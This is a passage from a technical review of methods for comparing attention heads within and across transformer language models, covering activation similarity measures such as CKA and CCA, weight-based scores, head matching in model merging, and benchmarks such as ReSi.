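Maiorca and colleagues state that specific heads are generally not identifiable across models. They cite Xu, as well as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), but neither source establishes this.

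Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoder features, not attention heads. They trained the autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two features' encoder weights and between their decoder weights. For Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, about 30% were shared.

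This result is a reason for caution about autoencoders, because each training run produces its own set of units. A model's architecture fixes its heads in advance, so the result can't show whether heads recur. The study does help with choosing a matching method, since semi-matching and one-to-one matching gave almost the same share of shared features. That may not hold for attention heads, which often have near-duplicates in their own layer.

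Xu's study is closer to the claim. It covers three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One of its four tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model should answer "Mary". Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with average values and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

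| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the recipient ("Mary") | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the giver ("John") | −33 | −32 | +1 |

As a control for the last two rows, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers changed accuracy by between −11 and +3 points on average. So each model depended most on a different type of head. The large drop in Pythia doesn't seem to reflect general damage, because removing its previous-token heads had no effect on a task about comparing years.

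Xu reports that no two of the twelve task-model combinations across the four tasks share the same most important type of head at a comparable effect size. This somewhat overstates the differences, because OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads in a task about who lives in which city, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

Xu's results show that a head type that matters for a task in one model may not matter in another, even if both models have heads of that type. They don't show that individual heads lack counterparts, because Xu did not score heads of different models against each other. The three models also differ in training data, architecture or both, and each was trained only once. Xu mentions an earlier experiment in which different heads were the induction heads in six seeds of a small model, but one would expect their positions to differ because the order of heads is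 arbitrary.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried to match heads across different models. They trained a classifier to detect hallucinated tokens from the attention ratio of every head in five models, then tested it on a sixth. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a hallucinated token as more suspicious than a correct one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Average AUC on unseen models |
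|---|---|
| Attention ratios, heads in their original order | 51.5% |
| Attention ratios, heads aligned across models | 57.1% |
| The model's own word probabilities | 59.8% |
| LEMON, which ignores the order of heads | 67.8% and 69.4% (two versions) |

Alignment therefore recovered some correspondence between heads, but not enough to beat the word probabilities, which don't use attention. LEMON also has more information, since it uses both whole attention patterns and the word probabilities. Without the probabilities, its two versions reached 64.6% and 65.6%, while a version that relied on the original order of heads reached 58.7%. The weak result for alignment could mean that many heads have no counterpart in another model, or just that this procedure fails to find the counterparts.

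### Defining a head by what it attends to

A different approach is to define a type of head by a behavioural score and ask whether every model has one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the simplest such score, the average attention that a head pays to the previous token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}A^{(h)}_{t,\,t-1}$$

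This score can be computed without a matching head in another model or a shared tokenizer. Attention sinks barely raise it. A head that always attends to the first token gets credit only at the second token, so it scores 0.05 in a 21-token sentence.

Trott tracked the highest score of any head during training, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In almost every run, this score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the score started rising earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

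The training curves of two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes 0.95. The curves also rose at similar times, which is better evidence of a match than the correlations, because any two curves that rise once and level off are highly correlated.

The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Bali's main score compares only heads in the same layer, so it would miss a counterpart in another layer that a behavioural score finds.

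A behavioural score measures only the attention patterns its designer chose. Trott's result shows that each seed develops at least one strong previous-token head, but not that the seeds have the same number of them or that a head without a label has a counterpart in the other seeds. Two heads with equal scores can also distribute the rest of their attention differently. Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

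Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, added such a test for another type of head. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In these phrases, the word that settles the meaning is also the previous token, so a plain previous-token head would score high too. To distinguish the two types of head, they subtracted each head's usual attention to previous tokens and also inserted words such as "kind of" between the two words.

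Few of the selected heads in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model kept attending to the clue under such changes, while several in the 410-million-parameter model did. Removing the selected heads made both models worse at telling the meanings apart, especially the smaller one. The smaller model's selected heads were therefore useful for the task even though their attention depended heavily on the clue's position.

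## Comparing attention heads by what they write and by their weights

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but heads with similar patterns can write very different things. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all heads in BERT's last layers attend mostly to the punctuation between sentences, so their patterns look much alike. For each head, Halevi and colleagues also computed the dot product of every pair of output vectors for 128 tokens. In the last layer, one head gave similar outputs to repeated words anywhere in the text, while the others mostly linked nearby tokens.

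Outputs are harder to compare across models because they have no shared coordinates like the token positions of an attention pattern. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns partly because they thought CKA, CCA and SVCCA could mislead when comparing models trained from different seeds. How justified that worry is depends on which of a head's two outputs these measures compare.

### Inner outputs have no fixed coordinates

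Let $z_t = \sum_s A_{ts} W_V x_s$ be the inner output of a head with 64 value dimensions, and $o_t = W_O z_t$ its written output. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, and replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$. The two outputs become

$$z_t \mapsto M z_t \qquad\qquad o_t \mapsto W_O M^{-1} M z_t = o_t$$

The attention weights don't depend on $W_V$ or $W_O$, so they also stay the same. The head has the same effect on the model for every input, but its inner output can look completely different.

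For example, suppose two heads have the inner outputs $(a, b)$ and $(a, c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ vary independently with a variance of 1. The cross-covariance matrix has a single non-zero entry, 1, and each head's own covariance matrix is the identity, so CKA is $1/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2)$, or 0.5. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is also 0.5. If the first coordinate is multiplied by 10 in both heads and the first column of each $W_O$ is divided by 10, the heads still write the same vectors, but the shared entry becomes 100 and CKA rises to 10,000/10,001. Making the same change to the second coordinate and column instead lowers CKA to 1/10,001.

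| Change to both heads | Linear CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA, 99% cut-off | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First coordinate × 10, undone in $W_O$ | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second coordinate × 10, undone in $W_O$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither head's function changes in any row, but only mean CCA stays the same, so it is the right choice for inner outputs. CKA and Procrustes similarity suit written outputs, whose scale the rest of the model receives.

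Weight decay makes some choices of $M$ more likely than others, though. It favours small weights, and for a fixed product $W_OW_V$, the sum of squared weights is smallest when $W_VW_V^{\top} = W_O^{\top}W_O$. The only freedom left under that condition is to rotate the inner output, and CKA ignores rotations. In models trained with strong weight decay, CKA on inner outputs may therefore be less arbitrary than the example suggests. Still, there is little reason to rely on inner outputs when the written output is available. Halevi and colleagues used inner outputs for their dot products, so a different $M$ could change which tokens look similar.

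### What is special about written outputs

In GPT2-small, a head's written output has 768 columns, but $W_O$ computes it from only 64 numbers, so it varies in at most 64 directions. Its covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the usual CCA formula fails. CCA can be computed on the 64 numbers instead, and it gives the same answer provided that no column of $W_O$ is a weighted sum of the others. The low rank also lowers the chance level of CKA, which on $n$ inputs is at most about $64/(n+64)$ rather than $768/(n+768)$.

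CKA on written outputs doesn't need the 768 columns either. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the centred inner outputs of two heads, $C = Z_1^{\top}Z_2$ their cross-covariance up to a constant, and $G_i = W_{O,i}^{\top}W_{O,i}$. The numerator of CKA is then

$$\lVert O_1^{\top}O_2\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(G_1\,C\,G_2\,C^{\top}\right)$$

where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the written outputs and all the matrices on the right are 64 by 64. The matrices $G_i$ record how strongly each $W_O$ amplifies each inner direction, which is the information that CKA on inner outputs lacks.

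CKA and Procrustes similarity ignore rotations, so they can compare what heads write across models whose residual streams use different coordinates. But they ignore rotations separately for each pair of heads, so they can't account for where in the stream a head writes. Even within one model, two heads can have a CKA of 1 while writing to unrelated directions, and a later layer that reads one head's directions would pick up none of the other head's output.

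Attention sinks cause a further problem. A head that has nothing to do on most tokens often attends to the sink, so it writes nearly the same vector each time. Suppose that two heads both do this on the same 90% of tokens. On the other 10%, each adds a fixed vector of length 3 and some content, which varies in ten other directions with a variance of 1 and is unrelated between the heads. Over all tokens, the switch between resting and active has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 9, or 0.81, while each content direction has only 0.1. CKA is

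$$\frac{0.81^2}{0.81^2 + 10\times 0.1^2} \approx 0.87$$

On the active tokens alone, the score is 0. The score for all tokens correctly shows that the heads act at the same time, but only the score for active tokens shows that they write unrelated things. A study should therefore report both scores, counting a token as active if at least one of the heads is active on it.

### One map for all heads

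A stricter test fits a single map between the two models' whole residual streams and compares every pair of heads under that map. If $Q$ is the rotation that best fits the stream of model A to that of model B, the score for head $i$ of A and head $j$ of B is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle O_i^{A}Q,\ O_j^{B}\rangle}{\lVert O_i^{A}\rVert_F\,\lVert O_j^{B}\rVert_F}$$

This is Procrustes similarity without a new rotation for each pair. Two heads score high only if they write similar outputs to corresponding parts of the residual stream. The chance level is also lower. Two unrelated 64-column heads have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.07 on 10,000 inputs, but their average score under a fixed map is 0, as long as the map is fitted on different texts from those used for scoring.

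A low score is harder to interpret, because the map may be wrong. The fit depends mostly on the stream's high-variance directions, and a head may write mainly to low-variance ones. One can check this by measuring, on new texts, how well the map predicts the part of B's stream that lies in the directions head $j$ writes to. If the prediction is poor, a low score for that head is weak evidence of a mismatch.

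It is also unclear how flexible the map should be. All layers share one stream, so the exact symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole model. But separately trained models may differ by more than a rotation. If so, a general linear map or a separate map for each layer would fit better, but the extra freedom would also make it easier to align heads that don't correspond. Bali's finding that the stream is more stable across seeds than the heads is encouraging, although Bali compared scores on different scales.

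No published study seems to have scored individual heads in this way. The closest work is on model merging, which combines the weights of several networks into one.

### Head matching in model merging

Averaging two networks' weights works only if the averaged parts correspond, so merging two separately trained transformers first requires matching their heads. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) does this for BERT models trained from different seeds. The method correlates the features of an attention layer in one model with those in the other, uses the correlations to match whole heads, and then pairs the features within each matched pair of heads.

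The test measures the loss barrier, which is roughly how much the loss rises along the path from one model's weights to the other's. The barrier was 3.97 when the method ignored the boundaries between heads and 4.13 when it kept the heads in their original order. Matching whole heads in any order gave a lower barrier than either. This is evidence that BERT's heads correspond as units across seeds, though not necessarily at the same positions.

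In one layer, the table of feature correlations also clearly showed the boundaries of the 12 heads. After matching, the table had a dark diagonal surrounded by blocks of higher correlation. The diagonal is weak evidence because the method chose those pairs for their high correlations. The blocks are more informative because they include features that the method didn't pair with each other. Neither result shows that every head has a close counterpart, since a matching can lower the barrier even if some of its pairs are poor.

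Other merging methods also match heads first and then the units within them. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) uses activations to align the heads of a music model with those of a speech model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) matches heads and units using the weights, and proves that reordering the heads and then the units inside each head changes the attention output only by reordering it in the same way.

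Reordering is only a small part of the freedom that $M$ allows, however. If the inner outputs of two matching heads differ by a rotation or a stretch, no reordering will line them up. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, avoid the problem by merging the products $W_OW_V$ and $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ instead of the separate matrices. They show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose two heads are identical except that one has its query weights multiplied by $c$ and its key weights divided by $c$. Averaging the matrices separately multiplies the attention scores by

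$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4}$$

With $c = 10$, the merged head's scores are about three times too large, even though the two original heads behaved identically. The same happens to the written output if $W_V$ and $W_O$ differ in this way.

The products remove the arbitrary coordinates inside the head but not those of the residual stream. Maurya and colleagues can ignore the stream's coordinates because they merge fine-tuned copies of one model, which start with the same coordinates. For models trained from different seeds, their method would first need a map between the models' residual streams.

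In *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023) allow a unit in one model to match several units in the other, which also lets them combine models of different sizes. They report that this soft alignment plays a significant role in merging transformers. This may be because many units have no single counterpart, but soft alignment could also help by averaging out errors.

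### Scores on queries, outputs and whole sublayers

Studies that apply the layer measures to attention mostly compare something other than one head's output with another's. The SVCCA variant in *Looking Inside LLMs*, for example, scores query vectors, which help determine where a head reads. It averages each head's queries over the tokens of a generated answer, so that 400 questions give an activation matrix with 400 rows. It then scores pairs of heads within one model by

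$$S = \sum_q \operatorname{artanh}(\rho_q)$$

where the $\rho_q$ are the canonical correlations after truncation. This function, the Fisher transform, gives extra weight to high correlations: one correlation of 0.99 adds as much as almost five of 0.5.

Because $S$ is a sum, it also grows with the number of directions that survive the cut-off. A head with varied queries can therefore score higher than other heads with every partner, whether or not it resembles that partner. Chance also raises $S$, because there are only 400 rows. If all 128 query columns of a Llama-3-8B head survived the cut-off, even unrelated heads would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.32. The paper uses canonical correlations because they resemble the correlations used in brain research, and doesn't claim they are better than CKA.

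The paper links each head to those it most resembles and uses the resulting graph to decide how many weights to remove from each layer and head. With 70% of the weights removed from Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 20.1, compared with 30.3 when the graph guided only the choice between layers and 40.1 when it guided only the choice between heads. The similarities thus contain useful information, but more of it seems to concern layers than individual heads.

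Halevi and colleagues also worked within one model, and they compared tokens within each head rather than one head with another. Their table of dot products is the same kind that CKA builds in its second step, before centring. Centring two heads' tables and computing the cosine between them would therefore compare the heads.

Researchers have mostly used CKA itself to compare whole attention sublayers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) applies linear CKA to 11 sites in every transformer layer, including the combined outputs of all the heads before the output projection and the result after it. The scores before the projection depend on each head's arbitrary coordinates, since stretching one head's coordinates could make that head dominate the others in the layer. The scores after the projection don't have this problem.

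*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses linear CKA to compare the attention sublayer outputs of models trained from different seeds. It notes that a high CKA doesn't identify which features the models share. A high CKA also doesn't show that the models' heads correspond, because different sets of head outputs can add up to the same sublayer output.

### The composition score and the projection kernel

Weights describe a head without reference to any particular text. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021 to find out whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes. If $W$ is the earlier head's product $W_OW_V$ and $W'$ is a matrix through which the later head reads, such as its $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the score is

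$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert W'W\rVert_F}{\lVert W'\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, show what this formula rewards. A singular value decomposition lists the directions $u_j$ that $W$ writes to, with their strengths $\sigma_j$, and the directions $v'_i$ that $W'$ reads from, with strengths $\sigma'_i$. The squared score is then

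$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i'^2\,\sigma_j^2\,(v_i'\cdot u_j)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i'^2\ \sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

so each overlap between directions counts in proportion to the squares of both strengths. Suppose that each head has two directions, with strengths of 10 and 1. If only the strong directions coincide, the score is 100/101, or 0.99. If only the weak ones coincide, it is 0.01. In GPT2-small, the top-scoring pairs typically got most of their squared score from the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms.

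Yamagiwa and colleagues propose the projection kernel instead, which counts all overlaps equally. It takes the subspaces that two weight matrices span, such as the directions one head can write to and the directions another's queries read from, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert_F^2$$

Here the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. The result ranges from 0 to 64 for 64-dimensional heads. In the example with two directions per head, it is 1 out of a possible 2 in both cases. The projection kernel thus relates to the composition score much as CCA relates to CKA. Replacing $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$ doesn't change the subspace, so the arbitrary inner coordinates don't affect the result.

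Counting all directions equally isn't always an improvement, since a head's strongest directions may well be the ones that later heads use most. But a large singular value doesn't mean that the model uses a direction, because the inputs may hardly vary along it. As a compromise for merging, Maurya and colleagues measure the distance between two weight matrices in a way that emphasizes the directions in which the inputs actually vary.

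The projection kernel and the composition score agree well over all pairs of heads in GPT2-small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either score, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19, partly because a pair needs to rank high on only one score to be included. Yamagiwa and colleagues found clearer evidence of a difference when they rewrote the weights in a simpler form that leaves the model's output unchanged. For each score, they counted the heads with known functions in a diagram of the 60 strongest links, before and after the rewrite. The count fell from 22 to 21 with the projection kernel and from 14 to 6 with the composition score.

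### The chance level of the projection kernel

Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap by chance. Each direction in one has on average 64/768 of its squared length in the other, and there are 64 such directions, so the expected projection kernel is

$$\frac{64^2}{768} \approx 5.3$$

out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance, which gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11. When they compared weights of the same type in GPT2-small (queries with queries, keys with keys and so on), the average over all pairs of heads was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance.

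Trained heads probably all favour some of the same directions of the residual stream, so a score well above that of random subspaces doesn't show that two particular heads are alike. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the random distribution for significance tests, because even the type of comparison closest to it had a different spread. A fairer baseline for a pair of heads is the scores of other pairs at similar depths in the same model.

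### Do heads of the same class have similar weights?

To test the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues used heads whose function was known from the task in which a model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. In GPT2-small, 36 of the 144 heads belonged to seven classes, such as induction heads and previous-token heads. A good measure should rank pairs from the same class above other pairs. ROC-AUC is the chance that it does so for a random pair of each kind, so guessing scores 0.5. PR-AUC shows how far same-class pairs dominate the top of the ranking. These are the averages over classes and types of weights:

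| Measure | GPT2-small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, projection kernel | 0.809 | 0.866 | 0.781 |
| ROC-AUC, composition score | 0.785 | 0.844 | 0.804 |
| ROC-AUC, linear CKA | 0.715 | 0.533 | 0.509 |
| PR-AUC, projection kernel | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| PR-AUC, composition score | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| PR-AUC, linear CKA | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.024 |

CKA did little better than guessing in two of the three models by ROC-AUC, but it was comparing weight matrices, so this isn't evidence against CKA on head outputs. It treated a head's 64 inner coordinates as if they were 64 inputs, and therefore paired coordinate 1 of one head with coordinate 1 of the other, although the order and directions of these coordinates are arbitrary. The chance level is also high with 64 "inputs" and 768 columns, reaching 0.92 if all columns vary independently. That would explain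 why the average score in GPT2-small was 0.81 even though most pairs of heads have different functions.

The projection kernel had the highest PR-AUC in every model, but its values are low. So few pairs of heads belong to the same class that a random ranking would score only about 0.001 in GPT2-small, so the projection kernel's 0.047 is much better than chance. Still, most of the top-ranked pairs usually don't belong to the same class. Some pairs that count as errors may be alike in ways the labels miss, since a head can have several functions.

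The averages don't show how well the projection kernel did on the key weights of GPT2-small's induction heads, where its PR-AUC was 0.685, compared with 0.066 for the composition score. This makes sense because induction heads find the right token by reading what previous-token heads have written there, so their keys should read from similar directions. However, all six heads are in neighbouring layers, and three are in the same one. Heads in the same layer usually overlap more than average whatever they do, so some of the similarity may come from depth. Comparing pairs of these heads only with other pairs from the same layers would show how much.

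### Why weights need an alignment across models

All these tests compared heads within one model. Across models, the projection kernel fails because it depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. If a copy of GPT2-small has its LayerNorm rewritten to allow rotations, we can rotate its whole residual stream at random without changing what the model does. Each head should then score 64 against its copy, but it will score about 5.3, as if the two were unrelated. Yamagiwa and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when both subspaces rotate together, but here only one has rotated.

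The map $Q$ from the fixed-map comparison would solve this, since it can rotate one model's subspaces into the other's coordinates. Two other options avoid the map. The first relies on the fact that rotating a model's whole stream doesn't change the overlaps within it. Researchers could compute a table of projection kernels between all the heads of each model, then look for the matching of heads that makes the two tables agree best. This would match heads by their connections to other heads.

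The other option uses the vocabulary as a common reference. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe a head by the tokens whose output vectors (the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens) lie closest to the head's subspace. In GPT2-small, one head was close to many political words and another to personal pronouns. Rotating the stream rotates the token vectors and the subspace together, so these closeness values could be compared between models with the same vocabulary. But the lists of closest tokens were hard to interpret in early layers, and even a clear list was often not enough to tell what the head does.

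### Grouped-query attention

Many recent models, including Qwen2-0.5B, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix but have their own query and output weights. Any two heads in a group therefore have identical key and value subspaces, and a projection kernel of 64 between those subspaces is a result of the architecture alone. The shared matrices produced many ties in the scores Yamagiwa and colleagues use to find heads with unusually many strong links, so they left Qwen2 out of that analysis.

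Sharing also limits how the inner coordinates can change. Any $M$ applied to the value matrix affects every head in the group, so each head's $W_O$ must undo it. The inner outputs of heads in one group therefore share coordinates, but those of heads in different groups or models do not. A method that matches two such models by reordering their weights has to match whole groups first and then the heads within them. Comparing what the heads write avoids these complications, because each head still adds its own vector to the stream.

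## When similar components do different things

Suppose that one attention head writes the vector $v_t$ at each token $t$, and another writes $-v_t$. If $X$ is the centred activation matrix of one head, the other's is $-X$, and the standard layer measures all give the pair a perfect score:

- CKA compares the tables $XX^{\top}$ and $(-X)(-X)^{\top}$, which are equal.
- CCA can put a minus sign in its weights for one of the heads, so every canonical correlation is 1.
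- Procrustes similarity can choose $Q = -I$, which counts as a rotation because $Q^{\top}Q = I$.

But the heads push the model's prediction in opposite directions. A transformer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's output vector. Suppose adding $v_t$ raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 and doesn't change the logit of "John". Ignoring the final normalisation, this multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by $e^2$, or about 7.4, while adding $-v_t$ divides them by the same factor.

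The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives two representations that differ only in sign as an intuitive example of equivalence. This is reasonable for whole layers, because the next layer can flip the signs of its own weights. It is less reasonable for individual attention heads, because later layers receive only the sum of all the heads' outputs and can't flip the sign of one head's contribution without flipping the others.

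Uniform rescaling causes a similar problem. A head that writes $v_t/100$ also scores 1 against the original, although it barely affects the prediction. Some weight comparisons also ignore sign. $W_O$ and $-W_O$ span the same subspace, so the projection kernel between them is at its maximum of 64. The fixed-map comparison preserves the sign and would score the opposed heads at −1.

### Name movers and negative name movers

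GPT-2 small has heads that come close to this example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 heads that do most of this task. Three of them, called name movers, attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

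To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's $W_OW_V$ and converted the result into logits, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they flipped the sign of $W_OW_V$ for the negative name movers, the name was in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

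The two types are still not exact opposites. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the negative heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

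The name movers and the negative heads attend to "Mary" for different reasons. The name movers do so because other heads reduce their attention to "John". The negative heads do so largely because the name movers have already predicted "Mary", and their attention to "Mary" falls when the name movers stop predicting it. The two groups' attention patterns should therefore differ on texts where earlier layers predict no repeated word.

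*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) adds that all five heads implement many relations besides copying or suppressing names. None of these studies computed CKA between a name mover and a negative name mover. It might be close to 1 on sentences that differ only in their names, but it is probably much lower on varied text.

### One attention pattern, different messages

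The Mary and John sentence also has heads that read from the same word but write different things. Four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They write a signal that keeps the name movers from attending to John. Another head, 9.7, attends to the same word but acts directly on the prediction. Wang and colleagues describe it as copying John's name in their main text but as writing negatively in their appendix. On the row for the last word, a pattern score would rate 9.7 as similar to the S-inhibition heads despite their different effects.

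Comparing written outputs would probably separate these heads, but it would not distinguish name movers from negative name movers. A pair should therefore pass both tests and a separate check of its sign.

### How function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the general problem for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinearity:

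$$h = W_1x \qquad\qquad \hat y = W_2h$$

Multiplying the hidden activations $h$ by an invertible matrix doesn't change a network's output if $W_2$ undoes the multiplication, as with a head's inner output. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different representations. They can also have identical hidden activations but different outputs if they share $W_1$ and differ in $W_2$.

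Braun and colleagues derive a formula that describes every set of weights with the lowest possible training error. Among these solutions, the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement. For example, in one solution the points for the different inputs form the shape of an elephant.

Why, then, do separately trained networks often have similar representations? One explanation that Braun and colleagues examine is robustness to noise in the weights. Errors in $W_2$ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in $W_1$ do more damage when $W_2$ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

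$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c\right)$$

where $H$ holds the hidden activations and $c$ is the same for every solution. All the solutions that minimise this loss have the same table of input-to-input similarities, so they differ only by a rotation. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the damage it does depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Good performance on new data doesn't fix the representation either.

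In a toy example, the inputs have two uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, and both weight matrices are the identity. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but CKA between the two versions is only 0.71. If noise of equal size is added to every weight, the part of the expected damage that depends on the solution is about 25 times as large in the rescaled version.

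However, robustness to weight noise does not solve the sign problem. The formulas of Braun and colleagues give a network trained to output $-y$ the same table of hidden similarities as one trained to output $y$, because the table doesn't depend on the sign of the output.

No complete theory exists for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran simulations with ReLU networks of 1,024 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. They reshaped one network's activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also took networks trained from eight random starting points and rescaled or added neurons while keeping the outputs exactly the same. When noise was added to the weights, these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, though those with duplicated neurons lost less because the duplicates'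 errors partly averaged out.

### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two layers' activations for an input $X$, and let $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ be the information that $Z_2$ adds about the input once $Z_1$ is known. They call the layers representationally similar if neither adds anything to the other:

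$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

Functional similarity for a task $Y$ is the same condition with $Y$ in place of $X$. If the correct answer $Y$ depends only on the input, representational similarity implies functional similarity, because a layer that adds no information about the input can't add any about the answer. The converse is false because two layers can hold the same information about the answer while discarding different irrelevant details.

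Almudévar and Ortega then limit this to usable information, meaning what a chosen class of readouts, such as linear ones, can extract. The result still holds if combining any two readouts in the class gives another readout in the class.

This theorem and the results of Braun and colleagues are both true because they define function differently. Braun and colleagues define a network's function as the output it produces with its own $W_2$, while Almudévar and Ortega consider the output that some permitted readout could produce. The vectors $v_t$ and $-v_t$ hold the same information, and a readout that multiplies by −1 turns one into the other, so they are functionally similar for every task under the second definition.

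The two papers also define similarity between representations differently. Braun and colleagues compare geometry, whereas Almudévar and Ortega would treat the two toy networks with a CKA of 0.71 as identical if they permit all linear maps.

Braun and colleagues' definition of function is better for matching heads. The later layers of a trained model apply fixed weights to the residual stream, so they don't compensate if a head's output changes sign.

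Almudévar and Ortega also tested a graded version of their theorem on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models. They measured how much of each layer's variance a map from the other layer could reconstruct, and took the lower of the two values. As this value approached 1, the probability that the layers were functionally similar approached 1. Many pairs with low values were also functionally similar. None of the models used attention, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

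### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 24 similarity measures track differences between real networks, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). Since nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, the study used two substitutes for it.

Two tests judge a similarity metric against the models' predictions, checking whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three tests judge it against how the models were trained. They use groups of models trained on correct or random labels, with or without artificial clues that give away the label, or with varying amounts of altered training data. Models from the same group should score as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls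 as layers get further apart.

These are the results for BERT on film reviews. The columns for accuracy, outputs and layer distance give rank correlations, and the other three measure how well the scores separate the groups. In every column, higher is better and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Clues | Altered data | Layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
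| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| One-to-one neuron matching | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly, but models with higher PWCCA similarity tended to differ more in their outputs. A measure can therefore pass the layer test, which established CKA's reputation, and still predict behaviour poorly.

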